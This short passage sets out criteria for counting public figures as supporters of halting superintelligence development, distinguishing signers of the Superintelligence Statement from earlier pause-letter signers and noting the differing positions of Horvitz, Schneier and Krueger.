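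The Superintelligence Statement calls for a halt to superintelligence, so the people who signed it count as supporters of one. People who signed a statement in 2023 count only if they have said something similar since. Horvitz didn't favour even a six-month pause in 2023, and Schneier has since called pauses futile.

A signature on the Superintelligence Statement doesn't count as support for the shutdown Krueger wants. The statement would prohibit superintelligence, whereas he wants to end advanced AI development in general.
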